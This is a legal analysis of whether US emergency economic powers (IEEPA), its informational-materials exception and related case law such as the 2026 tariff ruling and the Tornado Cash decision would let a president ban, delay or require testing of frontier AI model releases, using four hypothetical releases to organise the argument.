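# Emergency economic powers and the informational-materials exception as limits on halting AI releases

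## How emergency economic powers work and what halting an AI release means

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US law that lets the president control a wide range of economic dealings after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Presidents have used it to freeze the assets of foreign governments, terrorists and hackers, and in 2020 President Trump used it against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat.

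Could a president use the same power to stop, delay or attach conditions to the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time? The appeal is speed, because IEEPA is already law and using it requires no new vote in Congress. Two events in June 2026 make the question practical. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) described a new executive order on AI as resting on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The same month, an order under export control law, which is separate from IEEPA, took two of the AI company Anthropic's models offline.

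### The wartime law that IEEPA replaced

IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), which Congress passed in 1917, six months after entering the First World War. Section 5(b) of that act let the president regulate foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit or property between the United States and any foreign country, but it excluded credit for transactions wholly within the United States. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service history, that Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) when he closed every American bank for four days in March 1933, although the country was at peace and the dealings were mostly domestic. Congress ratified the closure three days later, after the House debated the bill for 38 minutes without copies of it. The bill amended section 5(b) to make its powers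 available in any national emergency that a president declared, as well as in war.

For the next four decades presidents used old emergency declarations for new purposes. Harry Truman's 1950 declaration over Korea later supported sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia, and in 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on it to limit American companies' investment abroad. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 9 March 1933. A House committee called TWEA "essentially an unlimited grant of authority".

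Congress responded with two laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. In 1977, Congress confined TWEA to wartime again and passed IEEPA, which gave presidents a narrower set of powers for peacetime emergencies. The Senate report on the bill listed powers that IEEPA would withhold, including the power to take ownership of property and to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". (Congress restored a limited power of confiscation in 2001, for armed hostilities and attacks on the United States.) The domestic limit matters for AI because an American company can build a model in the United States and offer it only to American customers.

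Emergencies have been common and long-lasting, although the House committee expected them to be "rare and brief". According to the updated count by Casey and colleagues, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by September 2025, and 46 were still in effect. In January 2024, the figures were 69 and 39. The average emergency lasts nearly nine years.

### From declaration to penalty

Before using these powers, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad and endangers the country's security, economy or foreign policy, and must declare a national emergency over it. The president must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and must specify which statutes he or she intends to use. The president can then use the powers only against that threat.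 Section 1701(b), in the text published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most IEEPA sanctions, requires a new declaration for a new threat, so a president worried about AI models could not simply rely on the emergency over Iran.

The president uses these powers through an executive order, which often also declares the emergency. The order draws on a list in section 1702 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The list's nine core verbs allow the president to investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings, and to block them during an investigation. The dealings must involve property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court held that these verbs do not include a power to impose tariffs.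 The majority read the list as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An order can therefore bind an American company as well as a foreign one, if the property involved is subject to a foreign interest.

Congress has no veto at this stage, but the president must consult it beforehand "in every possible instance". The president must also report to it immediately on the threat, the chosen powers and the reasons for using them, and report again at least every six months.

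A department then writes the detailed rules. OFAC does this for most sanctions, and the Commerce Department did it for the TikTok and WeChat orders. IEEPA permits regulations "prescribing definitions", which could matter a great deal in an AI order because someone would have to define a model, a release and a user. The rules typically forbid a class of dealings and then allow some of them by licence, which is government permission for an act the order otherwise forbids. A general licence covers everyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence covers one applicant and can carry conditions, such as a time limit or a duty to report. The president may also require anyone to keep full records of the dealings that IEEPA covers and to provide information about them under oath, before, during or after they take place.

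The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the fixed sum in *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It still applies because a government shutdown left statisticians without price data for October 2025, and Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 levels. For a wilful violation, the maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1,000,000 and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The government has ten years to bring either kind of case, under a limit that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2024. In practice, many cases end without a trial. Under a typical set of sanctions rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and Findings of Violation*, OFAC can send a notice before it imposes a fine, negotiate a settlement or refer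 the matter to the Justice Department.

The civil penalty formula is easier to apply to paid AI services than to free releases. A forbidden hosting contract worth $10 million would expose the provider to a civil penalty of up to $20 million. Weights that a company gives away have no price, so the fixed sum might be the maximum for each violation. The total penalty would then depend heavily on whether the government counted the upload as one violation or each download as a separate one. Criminal liability does not depend on price. IEEPA also gives companies a reason to comply, because it protects anyone who follows an order in good faith from being held liable in court for doing so. A customer could therefore probably not recover damages from a provider that withdrew a model because the government told it to.

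### How Congress can end an emergency

An emergency under the National Emergencies Act ends when the president ends it, when an anniversary passes without a notice of renewal, or when Congress passes a joint resolution. Renewal has become routine. The oldest emergency still in force, which Jimmy Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, was last renewed in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

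The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot undo executive action that way. Two years later Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The law also requires each house to meet every six months "to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses have treated such votes as optional.

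The fight over tariffs on Canada shows how far a simple majority falls short of ending an emergency over a president's veto. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs. Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025) reported that the House had adopted a resolution in March, backed by its leaders, that barred it from ending that emergency for the rest of the session. In February 2026 the House passed its own resolution to end the emergency by 219 to 211, according to Fortune (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted that the Senate would be able to pass it by simple majority, because such resolutions can't be filibustered, and that the president would then veto it. An override would have needed 68 more votes in the House and 15 more in the Senate than those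 two votes produced. Casey and colleagues found that, up to January 2024, no emergency under the act had ended without the president's assent.

The courts did more. Nine days after the House vote, and more than a year after the president announced the Canadian tariffs, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling removed their legal basis. The tariffs had stayed in force until then because the lower courts paused their own rulings against them during the appeal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. An AI company could likewise lose a year to an order that turned out to be unlawful. Much would depend on whether it could win a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a measure while the case is decided, and keep it through an appeal.

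### What an order would act on

"Releasing a model" covers acts that the law may treat differently. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with its architecture they make up the working model. Anyone who has a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on without the developer's help. An order issued after publication can require the company, and perhaps hosting sites, to take down their pages, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

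With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send prompts and receive outputs. The provider can close an account, or all of a country's accounts, at any time, so an order against hosted access can take effect long after launch. Users may publish the text, code, images and other outputs they receive, which then circulate like any other document. Weights therefore resemble goods, hosted access is more like a service, and published outputs resemble ordinary publications, although each comparison is open to argument.

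A government could order a company to cancel a release, delay it, restrict who may use the model, or test the model first. A ban would forbid the release outright, with no end date. A delay would hold the model back for a set period or until an investigation finished. Even a few months' delay may cause a frontier model to lose much of its commercial value, because competitors keep improving their own models. Restrictions on use could, for instance, exclude customers in named countries, which is workable for hosted access but has almost no effect once the weights are public. A testing order could require the company to run specified evaluations, or give a government laboratory access, before launch. Unlike the other orders, it obliges the company to do something rather than refrain from it. In practice the categories overlap, since a testing rule with no deadline is also a delay, and a licence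 requirement can serve all four purposes.

Export-control law is separate from these emergency powers but can produce similar results. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that the Commerce Department issues under it are permanent law. They require neither a declared emergency nor a foreign interest in property. They apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign persons, whereas IEEPA also covers imports and financial dealings. ECRA and IEEPA set the same maximum criminal penalty, a $1,000,000 fine and 20 years in prison. Presidents Nixon and Ford used emergency powers under TWEA to keep export controls in force when the export statute of their day expired. But IEEPA's limits do not automatically apply to export controls, and a court could strike down an order under one statute that the other would have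 supported.

### Four example releases

Four imaginary releases separate the facts on which the legal tests turn.

| Release | Who releases the model | What users receive | Who may use it | What crosses the US border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A US company | Weights, free to download | Anyone | Weights, outward |
| B | A US company | Hosted access | Customers worldwide | Prompts inward, outputs outward |
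| C | A US company | Hosted access | Verified US persons only | Nothing, if the users and servers are in the United States |
| D | A Chinese company | Weights, free to download | Anyone, including Americans | Weights, inward |

Releases B and C offer the same service, but only B has foreign users, so any difference in the result must come from them. The company in C may still have foreign shareholders, lenders or suppliers, and it is unclear whether they bring the release within IEEPA. Release D clearly involves a foreign party, but American courts cannot reach that party, so in practice an order would have to bind the Americans who download the weights or the American sites that host them.

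To defend an order against any of these releases, the government would first have to show a threat with a substantial foreign source and a foreign interest in the property that the order touches. The command, whether a ban or a testing requirement, would have to fit one of IEEPA's nine verbs. The order would also have to fall outside the informational-materials exception, a clause of IEEPA that bars the president from regulating the import or export of information. Finally, it would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Failing any one of these tests would defeat the order as applied to that release.

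## The foreign threat and the foreign interest that an order needs

### A threat that comes from abroad

An emergency order against an AI release requires a foreign threat. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, a May 2025 tariff ruling, three judges of the Court of International Trade read section 1701 of IEEPA as setting four separate conditions. The threat must have a foreign source, it must be "unusual and extraordinary", the president must declare an emergency, and the order must "deal with" the threat. The president can meet the third condition with a signature. Whether the others are met depends on what the government fears, and for a frontier model there are at least three possibilities, which are foreign theft of the weights, foreign misuse of the model, and a danger that arises entirely within the United States.

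If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the threat has a foreign source even when the servers are in Virginia. An emergency declaration about such theft would resemble the one Barack Obama made in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, which covers the theft of trade secrets for competitive advantage. But a company holds the weights from the moment training ends, and a spy can steal them whether or not customers can use the model. Delaying a hosted launch would therefore do little to prevent theft, although a large launch may put copies in more data centres. An order to secure the weights better would fit the threat more closely. Theft is also a poor reason to stop a company from publishing its weights, since anyone could then download them freely. For release A, the open-weights release by a US company, the government would have to describe the threat as foreign governments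 or criminals obtaining the model by any means.

Foreign misuse makes a stronger case. Hackers abroad might use an American model to attack American hospitals, or a foreign laboratory might train a rival model on its outputs. The people causing the harm would be foreign, and the words "substantial part" leave room for an American contribution. An order that closed foreign accounts would address this threat directly, but one that also closed American accounts would need a further reason, such as evidence that foreign users routinely pose as Americans. The distinction hardly matters for published weights, because no company can confine them to Americans.

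The third candidate may be the most dangerous, but it fits the foreign-source requirement worst. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and its American developer is about to sell access only to Americans. The laboratory and the likely culprits are all in the United States. The government could point to imported chips, foreign-born researchers or the Chinese competitors whose progress makes the developer hurry, but the danger does not come from the model's inputs or the motives for building it. IEEPA does not define "substantial part", so a court would have some freedom in interpreting it. If imported components were enough, though, almost any American industrial hazard would have a foreign source.

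A president could still write a foreign threat into the declaration. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines a future president who ties fossil fuels to foreign adversaries and then uses IEEPA to ban imports of petrol cars. Cato treats the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision as ruling out that plan. That seems too optimistic, because the decision concerned tariffs, and blocking imports remains an ordinary use of IEEPA. It would be easy to draft a similar finding that an AI model is a foreign threat because foreign agents will eventually obtain it. Whether such a finding would survive in court depends on how closely judges are willing to examine it.

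### How far judges will question a declaration

Judges have traditionally done little to scrutinize a president's claim of an emergency. In 1975 the customs appeals court that upheld Richard Nixon's import surcharge declined to examine whether the emergency behind it was genuine, and the Court of International Trade said in 2025 that it would not do so either. The government went further in the 2025 case, arguing that courts could never question a president's assertion that an order deals with an unusual and extraordinary threat, because the matter was a political question with no legal standard for judges to apply.

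The judges rejected that argument based on the statutory text. The National Emergencies Act requires only that the president declare an emergency, which leaves the judgement to the president. Section 1701 is different, they reasoned, because it provides that the powers may be used only to deal with a qualifying threat and "may not be exercised for any other purpose". Congress did not make them available whenever the president "finds" or "determines" that such a threat exists. Courts already apply comparable language in trade law, such as when they review a finding that imports threaten an industry with "material injury".

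The panel then applied its reading to the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, which the president had justified by those countries' failure to stop drug trafficking. It held that to "deal with" a problem requires "a direct link between an act and the problem it purports to address". A dam deals with flooding by holding back a river, but a tariff on lawful goods does not stop a smuggler. The government's lawyers had described the tariffs as a way to put pressure on foreign governments. The panel concluded that this was not enough, because a president could justify any burden on anyone in the same way.

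Under this reading, an order that halted American releases to get Beijing to negotiate a treaty would fail, because the president would be using the releases as leverage. The president could easily justify an order cutting off accounts that foreign hackers were using. Most realistic orders fall between these two, and for them the government's evidence would matter, such as evidence of how many foreign users get through the developer's identity checks or how much a launch adds to the risk of theft.

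It is uncertain whether another court would adopt this reading. On appeal from the trade court, the Federal Circuit decided *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) on the words of section 1702 and did not rule on section 1701. The Supreme Court also decided the case without relying on section 1701. Three justices remarked that the government considered emergency declarations unreviewable, and treated this as one more reason to doubt that Congress had handed over so much power, but they did not decide whether the government was right. Justice Elena Kagan had made the same point to the government's lawyer at oral argument, according to the Washington Examiner's *Presidential emergency powers a looming issue at the Supreme Court*. An AI company can therefore use the "deal with" holding as an argument, but no appellate authority supports it.

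The litigation also did not settle what "unusual and extraordinary" means. The Brennan Center argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that long-standing trade imbalances could not qualify, but neither the trade court nor the Supreme Court ruled on the point. This argument would probably do little for an AI developer, because a model with a capability no earlier model had is a better candidate for an extraordinary threat than a decades-old trade deficit.

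Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks courts have become more sceptical of emergency powers as presidents have used them against large American companies. These companies can afford good lawyers and can raise constitutional claims that foreign targets often cannot. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Chachko counts sixteen emergency declarations in fifteen years that addressed domestic or mixed concerns, thirteen of them in the last five. Chachko would have courts presume that a broad emergency statute grants no new power over a subject that a narrower statute already governs. That presumption could require the government to use export-control law whenever its real concern was the transfer of an AI model abroad.

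In Chachko's examples, judges read statutes strictly rather than rejecting a president's claim of an emergency. In the tariff, eviction and student-debt cases, the government lost because the law did not grant the power it claimed. An AI company should probably expect courts to treat its case the same way. It could accept for argument's sake that the emergency was real and dispute whether the order fit the threat, or whether a foreigner had an interest in its model.

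### What counts as a foreign interest

An order must also concern property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". An important case on those words began in December 2001, when the Treasury froze all the assets of the Global Relief Foundation while investigating whether it supported terrorism. The foundation was an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan and Chechnya. It argued that no foreigner could have an interest in its bank accounts, because it was an American corporation and owned them itself.

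In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that IEEPA could reach a charity's assets even though the charity was a US citizen. Two of its three directors were foreign nationals, but the nationality of directors or shareholders doesn't change a corporation's citizenship. Easterbrook held that IEEPA is concerned with beneficial interests rather than legal ownership. A trustee who holds money for a child, for example, is its legal owner, while the child has the beneficial interest. If legal ownership were the test, he reasoned, Osama bin Laden could have put a fortune into an Illinois trust, told an American bank to spend it on weapons for al-Qaeda, and kept it out of the president's reach. Easterbrook said courts should instead ask "how assets could be controlled and used". The charity's assets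 fell under IEEPA because it spent its money abroad for the benefit of foreigners.

The court held only that an American charter gives no automatic protection, and it left the evidence about terrorism for the trial court. Judge Richard Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an "interest" might be tenuous in some cases and would need care.

OFAC's own definitions are broader still. Its regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and they list copyrights, contracts and services as property. The Justice Department's brief in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, another case about a Muslim charity, cites these regulations. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the definition of an interest in 2003. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a court might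 now examine that definition more critically. The government would reply that IEEPA expressly lets the executive write definitions.

Foreign customers are the easiest of an American AI company's foreign connections to analyze under these rules. A subscription is a contract that gives the customer a right to the service, and the president can forbid the company to perform it. That right does not by itself give the customer an interest in the model. A subscriber to a hosted service cannot sell the weights, copy them or decide who else uses them. The company holds the model for its own profit, unlike a trustee who holds money for somebody else. On this view, having foreign customers lets the government cut off only those customers. The government's best answer is Easterbrook's emphasis on use. If most of a model's computing time served foreigners, the government could argue that the model was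 being used for their benefit, much as the charity's money was.

Foreign investors have an interest in their shares, and the president can regulate those. It is less clear whether they also have an interest in the company's assets. Four months after the Global Relief decision, the Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule that shareholders do not own a corporation's property in *Dole Food v. Patrickson*, though under a different statute. Control could change the answer. OFAC treats a company as blocked when blocked persons together own at least half of it, and an American subsidiary that took orders from a foreign parent would resemble Easterbrook's hypothetical al-Qaeda company in Delaware, but a company in which a Canadian pension fund held 2% of the shares would not. If so small a passive stake were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large listed company in the United States, which is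 hard to reconcile with Congress's decision in 1977 to exclude purely domestic transactions.

Foreign employees do little to establish a foreign interest in a model. They have an interest in their wages and perhaps in stock options, but their employment contracts normally give the company whatever rights exist in the model. A foreign lender might matter more than investors or staff. If a foreign bank took the weights as security for a loan, it would hold a real but conditional interest in them.

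A further problem arises when the foreigner with the interest has nothing to do with the threat. In Global Relief, the government feared what would happen to the same money in which foreigners had an interest. An AI order might instead rest on a Norwegian shareholder's interest and a threat of Chinese theft, since China's wish to steal the weights is not an interest in them. The text refers to any foreign country, so it does not require the interest and the threat to come from the same one. But blocking the Norwegian shareholder's property would hardly deal with Chinese theft, and a court that followed the trade court's reading of section 1701 could reject the order for that reason.

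### Tornado Cash and property that nobody controls

Even a clear foreign interest does not help the government if the thing concerned is not property. Whether something counted as property decided the case of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. A user deposits coins in a common pool, receives a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same amount to a new address. Because many users' coins pass through the pool, an observer cannot easily match a withdrawal to its deposit. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, carry out each step automatically.

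At first the developers could change these programs. In 2020 they gave up that ability for the main pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and after that nobody could alter those programs, remove them or stop anyone from using them. North Korean hackers were among the users. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash and listed the addresses of the unchangeable programs, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019.

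Six Tornado Cash users sued, arguing that IEEPA gives no power to sanction open-source software that runs by itself, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled against them in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). It treated Tornado Cash as an association of its founders, developers and token holders, and the smart contracts as property in which that association had an interest. It viewed a smart contract as a standing offer that a user accepts by making a deposit.

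The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) gave "property" its ordinary meaning of something a person can own. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), a law firm's summary, identifies the right to exclude others as central to the reasoning. No one could exclude others from the unchangeable programs, and even after the sanctions the North Korean hackers could use them as before.

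The Treasury also relied on OFAC's broad definition of property, which mentions contracts and services. The court held that the programs were neither. A contract needs two parties, and the court found only one, as the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation notes. The programs were not services because nobody was doing anything for the user. They were closer to a tool that someone might use to provide a service. Willett acknowledged that criminals would exploit the gap and left it to Congress to close. Inverse Condemnation followed the reasoning but doubted that traditional ideas of property suit such software, and a different court could well share that doubt and rule the other way.

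The government did not challenge the ruling further. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 and argued that the case was over. The users pressed for a judgment, and the trial judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*. The appellate ruling binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It also protects only the software. Money Laundering Watch points out that the authorities can still pursue the people around it.

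Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in that the developer can no longer stop anyone from using them. A developer could therefore argue that nobody owns the published model for the purposes of IEEPA.

However, the analogy fails at several points. A smart contract runs on a shared network that no single person controls, but each copy of a set of weights is a file on a machine whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it. A website that offers the weights can take down the page, and its hosting is plainly a service. Many developers also publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, but a developer that claims a right to restrict users can hardly say it has kept no rights.

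Timing is an even greater weakness, because an order to stop a release would normally arrive before publication. At that stage only the developer has the weights and can exclude everyone else from them, so they are property under Willett's own test and *Van Loon* does not help the developer. Hosted models stay in that position permanently because the provider keeps control of them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* makes the same distinction for cryptocurrency, and warns that programs may remain within OFAC's reach if their developers keep the ability to upgrade them.

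Open weights are clearly property before they are uploaded, but perhaps no foreigner has an interest in them yet. Once they are uploaded, foreigners hold copies, but the model may no longer be property that an order can usefully block. The government would try to solve this problem by focusing on the transfer itself. Each foreign download gives a foreigner possession of a copy, and OFAC's definition of property includes future and contingent interests. Trade embargoes work roughly this way, forbidding a shipment before the foreign buyer receives it. The argument is weaker for a free release, where no buyer has ordered or paid for anything, but a court worried about a dangerous model might well accept it.

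### The four releases compared

| Release | Foreign threat | Foreign interest |
|---|---|---|
| A: US company, open weights | Strong if the fear is foreign misuse | Disputed before the upload; clearer for each foreign download |
| B: US company, hosted worldwide | Strong for foreign misuse | Clear in foreign customers' contracts, doubtful in the model |
| C: US company, hosted for US persons only | Weak, unless foreigners evade the checks | Weak, and dependent on investors, lenders or resident foreigners |
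| D: Chinese company, open weights | Strong | Clear in the developer's own rights, doubtful in copies Americans already hold |

Release D passes both tests most easily. The developer is foreign, and so is the source of any hidden flaw or deliberate sabotage in the model. *Van Loon* might protect an American who already has a copy, especially if the developer has given up every right in it, but an American site that hosts the file for a Chinese company is dealing with that company. For B, the government could safely order the provider to drop its foreign customers. That would turn B into C, which matters so much because it is what remains when a company has removed every foreign user it can find.

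In C the foreign threat is weak. Foreign misuse requires someone to get past the identity checks, and theft could happen without any release. The government could argue that the checks are inadequate, and it might win on this point if it had evidence of large-scale evasion. Judges would probably not question the declaration itself. But evidence of evasion would support requiring better checks, and a complete ban would be much harder to defend.

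The foreign interest is even weaker, though there may be some. Sanctions rules usually count permanent residents, and anyone physically in the United States, as US persons. A German engineer living in Ohio could therefore pass the company's check while still being a German national. The government would then have a foreign interest in the engineer's own subscription, but no obvious claim over American citizens' subscriptions or the model that all subscribers use.

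To stop release C completely, the government would need a foreign interest in the weights or in the company as a whole. A controlling foreign shareholder or a foreign bank with a claim on the weights might provide one. Most companies could remove such an interest by repaying the loan or restricting the account to citizens. The order would then lose its basis, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

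## Whether the power to regulate includes testing before release

Even if an order addresses a foreign threat and involves a foreign interest, it fails if IEEPA does not authorize the kind of command it gives. A ban is easy to support because "prohibit" is one of the statute's nine verbs. A duty to test a model before release is harder to support because none of the verbs refers to testing, inspection or safety. The government would have to derive that duty from a more general verb such as "regulate", and in February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to derive a power to impose tariffs from that verb.

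### What the nine verbs would do to a release

Section 1702(a)(1)(B) lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Its nine verbs apply to dealings such as acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing or exporting property in which a foreigner has an interest. In the tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan counted 11 kinds of dealing, which makes 99 pairs of verb and dealing. For example, an order that stopped an American site from sending weights to users in China would "prohibit" an "exportation".

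| Verb | What it could mean for a model release |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Examine who would receive the model, on what terms and for what use |
| Block | Freeze a transfer of the model while an investigation is pending |
| Regulate | Set rules for foreign dealings, such as identity checks on customers |
| Direct | Instruct a company to take a stated step, such as moving weights out of a foreign data centre |
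| Compel | Force an unwilling company to take that step |
| Nullify | Cancel the effect of an existing contract, such as one with a foreign hosting firm |
| Void | Treat such a contract as having no legal force |
| Prevent | Stop a particular transfer before it happens |
| Prohibit | Forbid a whole class of transfers, such as all those to a named country |

IEEPA doesn't define these verbs, and several overlap, so the table's reading is not the only reasonable one. "Block" is the closest to a delay. The clause allows it only "during the pendency of an investigation" but sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. A president who wanted a six-month delay could also prohibit the release for six months.

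### Why the Court found no tariffs in the word "regulate"

The drug-trafficking tariffs of early 2025 put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. A second set, over trade deficits, put at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. The rates changed often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Two small businesses sued in the federal trial court in Washington, while five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. The challengers won in both courts.

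On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. It ordered the Washington case dismissed because only the trade court could hear a challenge to changes in the tariff schedule. An AI order would not normally change that schedule, so a developer could probably sue in an ordinary federal court. Six justices joined the main parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, but only three joined the rest. Only the parts with six votes are binding precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

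The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Writing for the majority, Roberts accepted that "regulate" covers much of what a government does every day, but found that it does not ordinarily include taxation. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax the share trading it regulates. IEEPA also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

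The majority then looked at the neighbouring verbs, which all control foreign dealings, and found none that raises money. If "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters thought, Roberts added, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". Presidents had used IEEPA to block diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone and to forbid dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. None had used it to impose a tariff in almost half a century before 2025, which the majority also considered strong evidence that the power did not exist.

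Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. Kavanaugh argued that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA in 1977. Two years earlier, an appeals court had upheld Richard Nixon's import surcharge under the same words in TWEA. In 1976, the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld Gerald Ford's fees on imported oil under a statute that let the president "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh also thought the majority's reading was absurd because a president could stop every import from China but could not charge $1 on any of them.

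The majority answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree", because they take money from American importers for the Treasury. This reply is fair, since a list of powers can include a severe one without including every milder one. But Kavanaugh's objection has some practical force, because a president who may ban imports but not tax them has a reason to ban them, and the same could happen with AI models.

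The majority expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, so the decision neither approves nor forbids a testing requirement. Its reasoning suggests that a court would compare such a requirement with the powers listed alongside "regulate" in IEEPA and with how presidents have used the statute. A testing requirement is similar to those other powers because it controls what a company does and raises no revenue. Past practice gives it less support, since no president has used IEEPA to make an American company test its own product before releasing it.

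In a separate opinion joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Kagan gave quotas and quarantines as examples of what the power to regulate imports does cover, and described them as limits on the quantity or quality of foreign goods. That remark would help the government. A quarantine holds goods back until officials are satisfied that they are safe, and a rule that Americans could not download a Chinese model until a laboratory had tested it, as in release D, would work in much the same way. The analogy is weaker for a model built in the United States, because no one imports it.

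### From demanding records to requiring tests

The government's safest course would be to demand records and sworn reports under section 1702(a)(2), which also covers contracts, letters and other papers. It can use this power even before a transaction takes place, and the leading developers already test their models before release, so demanding their existing results could give the government much of what it wants.

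It is less clear that the government could demand test results that do not yet exist. It would argue that the statute calls for "complete information", and that a sworn account of a planned release is incomplete if nobody knows what the model can do. The duty to keep records also shows that the president can make a company create documents. The company could reply that swearing it never ran the test is a complete and truthful answer. The company seems to have the better argument, because people normally supply information they already have. But a rule limited to existing results would give developers a reason to test less.

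The reporting power also has the same foreign limits as the rest of IEEPA, so the developer in release C, which serves only Americans, might have little to report. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers to report safety-test results, but it based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a separate statute about industrial supply.

The government might rely on the power to "investigate" to require a new test. It could argue that officials must run a model to judge whether foreign hackers would misuse it, and that "use" is one of the dealings the president may investigate. If the president also blocked the transfer, the release would have to wait for the result. The Treasury similarly froze the Global Relief Foundation's assets while it investigated the charity.

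However, an investigation usually starts from a suspicion about particular people or dealings, whereas a testing programme would cover every new model, whether or not anyone had raised a concern. The verb "investigate" also lets the government examine something, which is different from making a company do the examining. It could therefore support a single test based on specific evidence, such as intelligence that a foreign military planned to use a certain model, but it is a poor basis for routine testing.

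"Direct and compel" fits better in one respect, because these verbs refer to imposing duties to act. Running a model in an evaluation is also literally a "use" of it, so the government could argue that a testing duty compels a use of property. In the tariff case, the government's lawyers described "compel" and "prohibit" as opposite ends of a range, with "regulate" between them. The majority replied that tariffs fall outside that range because they raise revenue. A testing duty raises no revenue, so it could plausibly fall within the range.

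The best-known use of these verbs, however, was to move existing property. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the justices upheld orders that made American banks transfer Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. A testing order would make a company's staff do skilled work and produce new knowledge, and it need not move any property. Jackson's separate opinion in the tariff case would add to the difficulty because it relies on the committee reports behind IEEPA. The Senate's report describes a power to "control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved", and a test on the developer's own servers would not control or freeze any such transaction.

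The government could instead order the company to give a copy of the model to a federal laboratory. That would at least be a transfer, but Congress left TWEA's power to take foreign property out of IEEPA, as Jackson noted. The government would therefore have to show that it was borrowing the model to examine it rather than taking it.

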